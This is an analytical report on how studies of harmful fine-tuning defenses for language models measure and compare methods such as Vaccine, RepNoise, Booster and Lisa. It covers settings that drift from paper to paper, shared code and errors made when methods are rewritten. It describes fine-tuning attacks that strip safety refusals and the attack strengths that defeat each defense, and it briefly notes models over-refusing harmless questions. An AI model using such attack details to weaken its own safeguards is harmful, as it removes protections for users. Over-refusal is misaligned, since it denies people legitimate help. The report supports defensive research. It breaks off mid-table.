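# Baseline reimplementation and reproducibility in comparisons of harmful fine-tuning defenses

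## What does a comparison of harmful fine-tuning defenses measure?

Harmful fine-tuning means training a safety-aligned language model on data that contains harmful prompts with compliant answers, which weakens its refusals. The risk falls mainly on companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI, Mistral and others train their models on example prompts and answers that customers upload, then run the customised models on their own servers, where they may be liable for what the models write. A small share of harmful examples is enough to weaken refusals. When Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama2-7B on a thousand examples of an ordinary task, replacing fifty of them with harmful ones raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.3% to 21.9%. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024)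 consider accidental contamination more common than deliberate attack.

The same survey lists 27 defenses, all released between August 2023 and October 2024, and more have followed. A paper that proposes a new defense usually compares it with several older ones in a table of percentages, and readers rank the defenses by that table.

### The pipeline and where a defense can act

Most of these comparisons simulate a provider's work in two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider trains a model on harmful prompts paired with safe answers so that it learns to refuse. In the fine-tuning stage, the provider trains the aligned model on a user's dataset of n examples. The harmful ratio p is the share of these examples that are harmful, so the dataset holds p × n harmful examples and (1 − p) × n examples of the user's intended task.

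Researchers usually assume that the provider cannot pick out the harmful examples, which is a little pessimistic but defensible. When Huang and colleagues tested a widely used moderation classifier for their survey, it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones.

The simplest option for a provider is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in both stages with no defense, and every defense has to beat this baseline.

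An alignment-stage defense changes only the first stage. Its attraction is cost, since the provider pays for it once and not again with every customer. Three of the methods that recur in the literature work this way:

- Vaccine, from Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, disturbs the model's internal representations during alignment so that it learns to give safe answers in spite of the disturbance.
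- RepNoise, from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise, so that later training has less to recover.
- Booster simulates a small training step on harmful data and trains the model so that such a step teaches it as little as possible.

A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the training on user data instead:

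- SafeInstr, the name that later papers give to the recipe of Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, mixes a few hundred safety examples into the fine-tuning data.
- Lisa, from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternates between alignment data and user data, with a penalty that keeps each phase from drifting far from where the other one ended.

A post-fine-tuning defense leaves both stages unchanged and repairs the model afterwards, for example by zeroing the weights that seem responsible for harmful answers.

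### Two scores

Comparisons built on this pipeline report two numbers for the fine-tuned model. Take m harmful prompts that the model has not trained on. Write xᵢ for a prompt, yᵢ for the model's answer, and let u(xᵢ, yᵢ) be 1 if a classifier marks the answer unsafe and 0 if it does not. The harmful score is then

HS = (100 / m) × Σ u(xᵢ, yᵢ)

and lower is safer. For finetune accuracy, take k test examples from the user's own task and let c(j) be 1 if the model gets example j right and 0 otherwise:

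FA = (100 / k) × Σ c(j)

A comparison needs the second score because a model that refuses every request would have a harmful score near zero, but no customer would pay for it.

### One cell, from start to finish

*Booster* appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, with public code. Its default experiment uses Llama2-7B, the user task SST2 (deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative), p = 0.1 and n = 1,000. *Booster* tests five methods in this experiment, and each harmful score in the resulting table comes from the following steps.

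Huang and colleagues start from the version of Llama2-7B without Meta's safety training and align it themselves on 5,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, going through the data 20 times. They use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For Booster and RepNoise, they also include harmful prompts with harmful answers at this stage, because both methods require examples of answers the model should learn not to give.

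The attack then fine-tunes the model on a user dataset of 900 SST2 sentences and 100 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers that human annotators have labelled safe or unsafe. Training again makes 20 passes over the data, ten examples at a time, for a total of 2,000 updates, and includes each harmful pair 20 times.

Next the researchers ask the fine-tuned model 1,000 questions from the BeaverTails test set and save its answers. A classifier published with the dataset labels each answer safe or unsafe. It labels 337 of the undefended SFT model's 1,000 answers unsafe, so the table cell shows 33.7. The accuracy beside it comes from 872 SST2 test sentences.

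| Method | Where it acts | HS (lower is safer) | FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | no defense | 33.7 | 93.12 |
| RepNoise | alignment stage | 32.1 | 93.00 |
| Vaccine | alignment stage | 28.3 | 93.69 |
| Lisa | fine-tuning stage | 23.7 | 92.32 |
| Booster | alignment stage | 8.3 | 93.23 |

This cell does not include SafeInstr. The best and worst accuracies differ by only 12 sentences out of 872, so the whole ranking depends on the harmful scores. Booster is far ahead on those scores, while RepNoise is barely distinguishable from using no defense.

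*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) still uses this setup, comparing its own defense with SFT, Vaccine, Booster and Lisa using the same two stages and the same two scores.

### What the classifier counts

The harmful score counts flagged answers without measuring how harmful each one is. The Booster paper's sample answers include replies to a question about how deep to bury a body so that a cadaver dog will not find it. Only the Booster model refuses. The SFT model gives depths in inches, the RepNoise model states that no precise figure exists but recommends one anyway, and the Vaccine model gives a confused answer about how deep a Labrador would need to be buried. The classifier labels all three of these answers as violence, so each would add 1 to the count, although the Vaccine model's answer would help nobody.

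Annotators decided what counts as safe. In *BeaverTails* (2023), they judged each question together with its answer and labeled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from animal abuse to terrorism. In the larger release of the dataset, annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. A classifier trained on such labels inherits their inconsistencies, but it is hard to say how much this affects a harmful score. The error rates in the survey suggest that even a perfectly safe model would score about 3.6, yet all five models in the Booster paper score between 0.9 and 1.9 when the user data is clean. The classifier evidently makes fewer false alarms on plain refusals than on the survey's test data.

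*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) used a related classifier, also trained on BeaverTails, and found that it can flag repetitive or broken text as harmful. A model that has collapsed into gibberish may therefore be scored as harmful. Finetune accuracy helps somewhat to catch this error, since a collapsed model would probably fail at SST2 too. It is less helpful for detecting excessive refusal. Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples make a model refuse harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. SST2 could easily miss this because it only requires a one-word answer, positive or negative.

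Other papers measure harm differently, sometimes under a similar name. Rosati and colleagues average the classifier's raw scores, with no cut-off between safe and unsafe. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) also uses 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, but a different judge rates each answer from 0 to 1 on the StrongREJECT scale, based on how fully and convincingly it complies. The paper then averages these ratings. A mean of 0.5 could come from 500 fully compliant answers and 500 refusals, or from 1,000 answers that each score 0.5, so it can't be converted into a harmful score without going back to the answers.

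The choice of measure can change which defense ranks first. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compared Vaccine, Booster and a hybrid of the two after an attack. Booster on its own refused most often, 50% of the time. The hybrid refused only 20% of the time but had the best score from OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.315. Which defense is better depends on whether it matters more that the model refuses or that its answers contain less harmful content.

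### Three ways to doubt a number

Someone who doubts the 8.3 or the 32.1 would naturally ask whether it is reproducible, but researchers use that word loosely. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023), a review of the terminology, found that researchers use the same terms for distinct concepts. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS 2019 conference, calls work reproducible if the same data and tools give the result again, and robust if the result survives a different analysis of the same data, including one with rewritten code. It uses "replicable" for new data and "generalisable" for both new data and new tools. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "replicability" for a new team that writes its own code, which is closer to the earlier report's "robust". It is easier to set these terms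 aside and ask what exactly might go wrong.

The same code can give different numbers on different runs, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, and so does generating answers if the model samples its words. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* reports two runs of the same configuration without a fixed seed (the number that determines the random choices). One run kept 20% of refusals and the other 40%. The Booster paper may show the same effect. Its main table gives a harmful score of 8.3, but a side experiment that varies the amount of harmful data used in alignment gives 4.0 for 5,000 examples, the default amount. The paper names no difference in settings between the two. Scoring a limited number of prompts also adds chance error, which would remain even if training were perfectly repeatable.

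A rewritten method may also behave differently from the original. Vaccine, Lisa and Booster come from one research group at Georgia Tech, so their scores in the default cell come from people who know the methods well. RepNoise comes from Rosati and colleagues, who designed it for attackers who hold the model's weights and tested it on the chat version of Llama2-7B, which Meta had already safety-trained. Huang and colleagues moved it into their own pipeline, on a model without that training, and chose its settings. The 32.1 is therefore a result for their version of RepNoise. Even if rerunning their code gave 32.1 every time, that would not show whether their version is faithful to the original.

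Finally, a claim may not hold under other reasonable settings. Real fine-tuning datasets need not have n = 1,000 or p = 0.1. In the Booster paper's results, raising n to 2,500 while keeping p at 0.1 takes Booster's harmful score to 50.9 and Lisa's to 51.5, so a lead of more than 15 points shrinks to less than one. Changing the user's task has a larger effect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Vaccine has the lowest harmful score at p = 0.05 (4.5, against 4.9 for Lisa and 7.7 for Booster), Booster at p = 0.1 (9.5, against 10.0 for Lisa), and Lisa at p = 0.2 (14.9, against 17.3 for Booster). Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but a reader who saw results for only one of these values of p would think a different defense was best depending on the value.

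## How did one experimental setup pass from paper to paper?

Most of the settings behind Booster's 8.3 come from the Vaccine paper, which Huang and colleagues released from Georgia Tech in February 2024. Tiansheng Huang and Ling Liu then published three more defenses with various co-authors: Lisa in May, Antidote in August and Booster in September. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), a post-fine-tuning defense, estimates which weights matter most when the fine-tuned model processes harmful text, then sets the top fifth of them to zero.

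All four papers align a model, fine-tune it on user data and report the same two scores, with SST2 as the main user task. Antidote adds a third stage after fine-tuning that removes some of the model's weights. Much of the rest of the experiment changed from paper to paper.

### The settings side by side

The table gives each paper's default experiment on SST2. A dash means the main setup section gives no value. The Antidote column shows the 2024 version, though Huang and colleagues revised the paper as late as September 2025.

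| Setting | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote | Booster | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B | copied |
| Alignment data | safe answers from BeaverTails | safe answers from BeaverTails | 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails | 5,000 safe answers from the RepNoise group's enriched BeaverTails | replaced in Booster |
| Harmful ratio p | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | drifted, then returned |
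| User examples n | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | drifted, then returned |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 8 | 256 | 32 | drifted |
| Learning rate, alignment | 10⁻³ | – | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | drifted |
| Learning rate, fine-tuning | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | Booster "follows" Vaccine |
| Passes over alignment data | 50 | – | 20 | 20 | drifted |
| Passes over user data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | copied |
| Batch size | 5 | 5 | – | 10 | drifted |
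| Prompt template | own | – | – | taken from the three earlier papers | Booster "follows" all three |
| Harmfulness classifier | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | copied |
| Harmful test prompts | 500 | 1,000 (inferred) | 1,000 | 1,000 | doubled |
| Defenses compared | EWC, VLGuard, KL | Vaccine, EWC, VLGuard, BSO | Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa, LDIFS | Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa | outside methods gave way to the group's own |

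The number of test prompts for Lisa is inferred from its scores. One score is 44.7%, which would be 223.5 out of 500 answers, so Huang and colleagues must have used more than the 500 prompts they used for Vaccine.

EWC is a general method against forgetting, which penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier training. VLGuard mixes safety examples into the user's data. KL penalises drift in the model's outputs, LDIFS penalises drift in its internal features, and BSO is Lisa without its penalty. The Vaccine paper had only methods from outside the group to compare with. In the later Booster paper, two of the three rival defenses were the group's own, and in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* all three are. Convenience probably explains part of this, since a method with working code in the right format is much easier to include.

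The changes in p and n produce quite different attacks. In the Vaccine and Booster experiments, the model trains on 100 harmful examples 20 times each, for 2,000 exposures in total. The total is 10,000 for Lisa and 20,000 for Antidote, where the learning rate is also ten times as high.

The LoRA rank matters as well, because it limits how much training can change the model. LoRA adds to each d × k weight matrix the product of a d × r matrix and an r × k matrix, where r is the rank, so training adjusts r(d + k) numbers per weight matrix. The attention matrices in Llama2-7B are 4,096 by 4,096, so rank 8 means about 66,000 adjustable numbers per matrix, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. Rank 32 gives 1.6% and rank 256 gives 12.5%. The setup sections include no reason for changing the rank from 8 to 256 and then to 32.

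### The same baseline with different scores

The SFT baseline is the best place to see what the drift did, because it involves no defense that someone could have implemented badly. These are its harmful scores in the four papers, for Llama2-7B and SST2:

| Paper | n | HS, clean user data | HS, p = 0.1 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 1,000 | 48.6 | 55.2 | 6.6 |
| Lisa | 5,000 | 34.6 | 51.6 | 17.0 |
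| Antidote | 5,000 | 52.3 | 79.0 | 26.7 |
| Booster | 1,000 | 1.3 | 33.7 | 32.4 |

In the Vaccine experiments, the "safety-aligned" model gave unsafe answers to almost half the test questions before any attack. Huang and colleagues also tested a model that had skipped the alignment stage. On clean user data, it scored 34.2 and the aligned model scored 48.6 (lower is safer). The Lisa paper shows the same reversal, with 24.1 for the unaligned model and 34.6 for the aligned one. Defenses in the Vaccine and Lisa experiments therefore had little safety to preserve. In the Booster experiments, the aligned model refuses nearly everything before it is fine-tuned on harmful data, which is much closer to a real provider's situation.

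The most likely cause is the alignment data. For Booster, Huang and colleagues switched to a dataset that the RepNoise group had built by enriching BeaverTails. But they also changed the rank, the alignment learning rate and the batch size, so the published numbers don't isolate the effect of any one change.

Matching the settings doesn't remove the problem either. The Lisa paper includes a run with n = 1,000 and p = 0.1 that uses the same base model, rank, fine-tuning learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the user data as the Vaccine paper. The SFT baseline scores 44.7 in that run and 55.2 in the Vaccine paper. A bigger test set is unlikely to change a score by ten points, so something else probably differed too, perhaps in the alignment stage.

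Huang and colleagues define Vaccine's default as p = 0.1, where SFT scores 55.2 and Vaccine 48.2. But their comparisons across models and tasks, which are labeled "default setting", report 52.8 and 42.8 for Llama2-7B on SST2, exactly the scores from their experiment with p = 0.05. Someone who copied the default from the text would therefore run a harder test than the one behind most of the tables, one where Vaccine leads SFT by 7 points rather than 10.

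So harmful scores from these papers can be compared within one paper's table but not between papers, even when p, n and the base model match.

### What "following" an earlier paper justifies

Huang and colleagues justify several of Booster's settings by citing earlier work. They follow Vaccine and Lisa for the two metrics, Vaccine for the fine-tuning learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and all three earlier papers for the prompt template, which presents every question as an instruction, an optional input and a space for the response. Antidote cites Lisa for the metrics, and Lisa in turn cites Vaccine.

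This is a sensible habit for a template or a metric, where the main thing is that everyone uses the same one. It is a weaker reason for a learning rate, because the right value depends on everything else in the setup. Booster has four times Vaccine's LoRA rank and twice its batch size, so the old value of 10⁻⁵ does a different job there. The settings that did change get no justification at all. The paper promises an account of how the researchers selected the hyperparameters in an appendix, but that appendix only repeats the values. (A separate appendix describes a search over one parameter each for Vaccine and Lisa.)

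The learning rate deserves this much attention because the group had already shown how much depends on it. For the Antidote paper, which came out shortly before Booster, Huang and colleagues varied the fine-tuning learning rate on GSM8K, with p = 0.2 and n = 5,000:

| Learning rate | HS, SFT | HS, Lisa | Lisa's lead | FA, SFT | FA, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8 | 52.3 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
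| 10⁻⁶ | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 5.7 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1 | 64.4 | 15.7 | 23.1 | 13.6 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.8 | 73.2 | 4.6 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| 10⁻³ | 79.8 | 77.3 | 2.5 | 23.3 | 24.7 |

Of the five learning rates, the inherited 10⁻⁵ gives Lisa its largest lead over no defense (SFT). Part of that lead comes from learning less, since at this rate Lisa solves only 13.6% of the mathematics problems, against 23.1% for SFT. At 10⁻⁴, where the two methods learn the task equally well, the lead falls below 5 points. Huang and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that the older defenses fail when a user needs a high learning rate or many passes over the data. They call this a common weakness and offer Antidote as the remedy.

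The Vaccine paper used 10⁻⁵ before Lisa existed, so nobody need have chosen the value to favor Lisa. But a value that happens to suit a defense helps its results as much as one chosen on purpose, and the advantage carries over to every later paper that reuses the value.

### Who runs the same code?

Two papers can have similar settings without sharing code, because anyone can copy numbers out of a setup section. The repositories are better evidence, at least for the Georgia Tech group, which publishes its code on GitHub under the name git-disl.

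Huang and colleagues offer the code in the Vaccine repository, according to its README, both for replicating their paper and as a set of tools for evaluating defenses. They built it on the standard training program from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The code specific to Vaccine is short. At each update, it runs the model once to find the disturbance to the internal representations that would most hurt the model's safe answers, then runs the model again with that disturbance added and trains on the second run. The rest is general-purpose code, such as scripts that prepare SST2, GSM8K and a news dataset. To launch an experiment, a user supplies values for p, n and the strength of the disturbance.

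The Booster README has the same sections as Vaccine's, in nearly the same order. Huang and colleagues again describe a custom trainer built on Hugging Face's, prepare the same three datasets in folders with the same names, and demonstrate the code with 10% harmful data in 1,000 SST2 examples. Both files contain the misspelling "sueprvised", and both papers point to the same anonymous Hugging Face account for their alignment data. Booster almost certainly grew out of the Vaccine repository, though a line-by-line comparison of the program files would be stronger evidence.

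Lisa's code sits in the same organisation, and its first author is the same, which makes reuse likely. The evidence gets thinner beyond the group's own repositories:

- *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) presents T-Vaccine, which disturbs only a few layers of the model at each update and picks them at random, favouring the layers that react most to harmful data. The Vaccine README directs people with consumer graphics cards to T-Vaccine's repository. The two teams overlap, since Tiansheng Huang is an author of both papers, but a pointer in a README doesn't show that the repositories share code.
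- Wang et al., in *Panacea*, add a computed change to the weights after fine-tuning in order to restore refusals. Huang is a co-author here too, but the code has its own repository under another name, and a shared author doesn't settle where the code came from.
- *Antibody* (2026) tests its defense on Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B, the same three models as the Booster paper, and on three of the same four tasks. Its scoring seems to differ. On 1,000 prompts a single run can only give multiples of 0.1, and *Antibody* has harmful scores such as 2.52 and 1.29, so it used another test set, averaged several runs, or both.

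Copying can also change what people take a method to be, as when a choice about the test environment came to be described as a feature of the Vaccine defense. For Vaccine, Huang and colleagues trained one LoRA adaptor during alignment, merged it into the model and trained a fresh one on the user's data. They called this Double-LoRA and presented it as one possible implementation, with a single adaptor for both stages as the alternative. In the Lisa paper, they trained all the models this way. Two years later, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* lists the double adaptor in its description of Vaccine but not in its descriptions of the other methods.

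*Antibody* shows why it matters whose code produced a baseline. One of its baselines is Booster followed by Lisa, a combination that the Booster paper introduced. On GSM8K with Qwen2-7B, Huang and colleagues report a harmful score of 1.7 and an accuracy of 69.10 for this combination, and *Antibody* reports 1.00 and 69.07. The results are close, although the two tables may not use identical settings. We can't tell from the scores whether the *Antibody* team ran the git-disl code or wrote their own version. Running the existing code would show that it works on someone else's machines, while a new implementation would replicate the combined method and give much stronger evidence for Booster and Lisa.

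### The Antidote repository

On its organisation page, git-disl labels its Booster repository as official code but describes its Antidote repository as an "unofficial re-implementation" of the paper, even though that paper's first and last authors belong to the group.

Neither the paper nor the organisation's page explains the label. Three of Antidote's five authors worked at Dolby Laboratories, the audio company, and the 2024 version of the paper links to a project page, while the Lisa and Booster papers link straight to code. One possible explanation is that Dolby holds rights in software its employees helped to write, and a fresh version would let the university publish something without asking for those rights. This is a guess, and git-disl attaches the same label to AFOG, an attack on object-detection models, which it copied from the personal account of Zachary Yahn, who has published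 with Huang and Liu. The label may therefore be a formality that the group uses for several reasons.

People who download Antidote get a reimplementation, which is unusual for a baseline released by the original group. The group doesn't present it as the code behind the paper's results. If a later team runs it and gets a worse harmful score than the paper's 64.6, the cause could be the method, the team's settings or the rewriting.

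### Comparable numbers and shared mistakes

There is a strong case for shared code, largely because the methods take little time to run. In the Booster paper's measurements, alignment and fine-tuning together take 0.64 hours for SFT and 2.78 hours for RepNoise, the slowest method. All five methods together need about seven hours. A small university team can therefore run every baseline itself under identical conditions, which is far better than copying scores from older papers, given how much the SFT baseline's scores varied. Combinations also take little compute. Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine with Lisa, Vaccine with Booster, and Booster with Lisa, and found that Booster with Lisa had a better harmful score than either method alone.

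Shared code also protects against faulty rewriting, which is easier to get wrong than it looks. Booster is a good example. Write f for the model's loss on the alignment data and h for its loss on the harmful data (a lower loss means the model fits the data better). Let w be the current weights and w′ the weights after one simulated harmful step. Huang and colleagues update the weights against the direction

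g = ∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)), with λ = 5.

The two harmful terms almost cancel, and what remains discourages the model from learning quickly from harmful data. Computing g takes three passes through the model, and the Booster README prints a loop that performs them. Two steps are absent from that loop. PyTorch, the software underneath, adds each new gradient to the stored ones unless the program clears them, and the printed loop never clears them. It also never moves the weights back from w′ to w. Someone who typed in the loop exactly as printed would get

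g = ∇f(w′) + ∇h(w) − 4∇h(w′).

Here the harmful terms add up to roughly −3∇h instead of canceling, and this pushes the model to fit harmful data as badly as possible. Huang and colleagues tried a similar objective early on and dropped it because the model collapsed into repeating a single word. The complete trainer file may well contain both missing steps, in which case running the repository gives the real Booster. But someone who rebuilds the method from the README will get a different and probably broken one, and might publish its poor score under Booster's name.

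The trouble starts when people count the papers that agree. Suppose k papers each measure how far defense A beats defense B, and the i-th paper finds

Dᵢ = Δ + b + eᵢ,

where Δ is the true difference under fair conditions, b is an error that comes from the shared code and settings, and eᵢ is the error peculiar to that paper. If the eᵢ are independent of each other and of b, the average of the k results has variance

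Var(b) + Var(e)/k.

Adding more papers shrinks the second term but not the first. If five papers run the same trainer and rank the defenses in the same order, they test for chance error five times but test the trainer only once. The error b can come from something other than a bug, such as a learning rate that suits Lisa or a classifier that marks some kinds of answer too harshly.

The papers are not pure repeats. Each one adds new base models or tasks, so a defense that still works on Qwen2-7B has held up on a model that the Vaccine paper did not use. Surprisingly, the drift in settings also helps. It makes scores from different papers impossible to compare, but a ranking that holds across changes in learning rate, rank and alignment data depends less on any one lucky value. Vaccine's lead over SFT, for example, did not hold under Antidote's settings.

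The papers in this line vary other parts of the setup, but they all keep the BeaverTails classifier and the trainer. If either one favours one kind of defense, the results of every paper will be biased the same way, and only people who score and train with other tools are likely to notice.

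## Do Vaccine and RepNoise keep their results when rivals run them?

Vaccine and RepNoise are a good test of how a ranking depends on who runs the comparison, because each team has run the other's method. The two teams ranked the methods in opposite orders. In the experiments of Rosati and colleagues, who proposed RepNoise, models defended with RepNoise stay safe under attacks that completely break Vaccine. In the default experiment of the Booster paper, which comes from the Vaccine team, Vaccine does slightly better than RepNoise, and RepNoise does little better than no defense.

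One team may have implemented the other's method incorrectly. But the teams also used different models, attacks and metrics, and the methods have details that are easy to miss when reimplementing them.

### How Vaccine works

Huang and colleagues based Vaccine on an experiment in which they fine-tuned an aligned model on user data and measured how far its internal representations of the alignment examples drifted. They used the attention layers' outputs as the representations and measured drift by Euclidean distance. The drift was larger when the user data held more harmful examples. They conjectured that this drift breaks the model's refusals, so Vaccine trains the model to give safe answers while perturbing its representations.

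Let ε_l be a vector added to the output of layer l, and let ε = (ε₁, …, ε_L) collect these vectors for all L layers. Write ℓᵢ(w, ε) for the loss on the i-th safe answer when the model has weights w and all the added vectors are in place. Vaccine's objective is

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w, ε).

The inner maximum looks for the most damaging push of length at most ρ, and the outer minimum looks for weights that can withstand it. Finding the worst push exactly would be expensive, so Vaccine uses a first-order approximation. If g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer l, then

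loss with the push ≈ loss without it + Σ_l ε_l · g_l.

For a fixed length, this sum is largest when the push points along the gradient, which gives

ε_l* = ρ g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖.

Vaccine runs the model twice per update. The first run computes this push, and the second trains the model to withstand it. The method needs only harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

The norm in the denominator covers all the layers together, which makes ρ hard to transfer between codebases. Llama2-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 values per token in each, so the perturbation for one 100-token example covers about 13 million values. With ρ = 5, it changes a typical value by about 0.0014. Longer answers or larger batches make that change smaller for the same ρ, assuming the code takes the norm over the whole batch, as the printed algorithm implies.

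Vaccine's results depend a good deal on the perturbation strength, ρ. In the group's own test on SST2 with p = 0.1, the harmful score is 54.4 at ρ = 1, close to the SFT baseline's 55.2. At ρ = 10 it falls to 44.2, but accuracy also falls, from 94.4 to 89.0.

In another experiment in the Vaccine paper, Huang and his co-authors saved time by searching for a new push only once every τ updates. SFT scores 59.2, ordinary Vaccine 50.4, and Vaccine with τ = 10,000 53.2. The default alignment run has 20,000 updates (2,000 examples, 50 passes, batches of five), so if this experiment used it, the search happened about twice. The printed algorithm uses no push in the updates between searches, so those two updates would account for two thirds of Vaccine's reduction in the score, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the real code keeps the old push between searches, or perhaps the score is partly luck. Someone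 reimplementing this version from the paper would have to guess whether to keep the old push.

### How RepNoise works

RepNoise also uses harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues collect pairs in which the same harmful question has a safe answer and a compliant one, and they train the model on the loss

ℒ = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent.

Here ℓ_stability is the ordinary loss on the safe answers. ℓ_ascent is the loss on the harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training raises it. ℓ_noise measures how far the model's internal representations of harmful text are from random Gaussian noise.

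The noise term is there because raising the harmful loss alone mostly changes the last layers. The earlier layers still hold the information needed to write harmful answers, and an attacker can recover it with a little training. In theory ℓ_noise is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of the representations, so the team estimates a different distance from samples. This is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose standard form is

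MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2 E[k(z, u)],

where z and z′ are representations of harmful text, u and u′ are draws of noise, and k is a similarity that shrinks with distance, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²). The "multi-kernel" version used here combines several widths σ. The distance is zero when the two distributions match.

RepNoise needs both its noise term and its ascent term. After the strongest attack, the undefended chat model scores 0.73 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while RepNoise scores 0.12. RepNoise scores 0.71 under the same attack without the noise term, and 0.77 under even the weakest attack without the ascent term.

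The program also does three things that the formula leaves out:

- It masks the tokens that the safe and harmful texts share, mainly the question, so that the model doesn't forget how to read harmful questions.
- It computes the harmful loss at every layer, by attaching the model's output head to each layer's activations, and averages the results.
- It takes the logarithm of that average, because the raw loss can grow large enough to swamp everything else.

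Removing either the mask or the layer-by-layer loss raises the score under the strongest attack to between 0.65 and 0.74. A reimplementation based on the formula alone would therefore lose most of the protection.

There is a worse trap in the weights. The training procedure printed in the appendix of the RepNoise paper minimises

ℓ_stability + β · (1/L) Σ_l ℓ_noise,l − α · log[(1/L) Σ_l ℓ_ascent,l],

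with α and β the other way round. The main experiments use α = 1 and β = 0.001. According to the formula in the main text, noise gets a weight of 1 and ascent 0.001. According to the appendix, it's the reverse, so the ratio between the two weights differs by a factor of a million. The rest of the paper doesn't settle the matter: one appendix treats β as the amount of noise, and another treats it as the weight on raising harmful loss.

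The score depends heavily on β. Under the strongest attack, it is 0.12 at β = 0.001, 0.38 at β = 0.01 and 0.75 at β = 0.0001. For their comparison, Huang and colleagues list the original values, α = 1 and β = 0.001, but don't say which term each one multiplies. Anyone who reuses these values has to read the RepNoise code to find out.

### Two tables with opposite orders

Rosati and colleagues attacked the chat version of Llama2-7B with harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails and nothing else. They varied the number of pairs and the learning rate, and scored the answers to 300 unseen harmful questions. These are mean classifier scores, and lower is safer:

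| Attack (learning rate, examples) | No defense | Vaccine, ρ = 1 | Vaccine, ρ = 10 | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
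| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Vaccine helps against only the weakest of the six attacks. RepNoise withstands all six, although its designers found a stronger attack that defeats it, using a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 examples.

Huang and colleagues got a very different picture. The table below gives harmful scores from their Booster experiments. Each row changes one thing from the default, which is SST2 with Llama2-7B, p = 0.1 and n = 1,000. (AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions, for which they used 700 examples and 100 passes.)

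| Change from the default | SFT | RepNoise | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 |
| n = 500 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 |
| n = 2,500 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| p = 0.2 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| GSM8K | 23.2 | 23.8 | 10.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.7 | 36.5 | 43.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 64.3 | 63.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.5 | 33.9 | 16.8 |

Vaccine leads RepNoise by 3.8 points in the default row, which may or may not exceed chance error, but by 13 to 19 points on GSM8K, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B. The order depends on the setting. RepNoise is ahead on AlpacaEval, where Vaccine does worse than no defense, and the two are nearly level at p = 0.2 and n = 2,500.

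Results differ much more for RepNoise than for Vaccine between the RepNoise and Booster experiments. In both, Vaccine works against light attacks but becomes less effective as the attack gets heavier. In the Booster experiments, it cuts the harmful score by two thirds at n = 500 and by almost nothing at n = 2,500. RepNoise removes more than 80% of the harm in most of its designers' tests, but never more than about a tenth in the Booster experiments with Llama2-7B and SST2. The main thing to explain is why RepNoise did so much worse in the Booster experiments.

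### What changed between the two experiments

The next table lists the differences that could have changed the order.

| Difference | RepNoise paper | Booster paper | Can the evidence isolate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama2-7B-chat, with Meta's safety training | Llama2-7B without it, aligned by the researchers | largely, for RepNoise |
| Weights trained | all, for RepNoise | LoRA, rank 32 | no |
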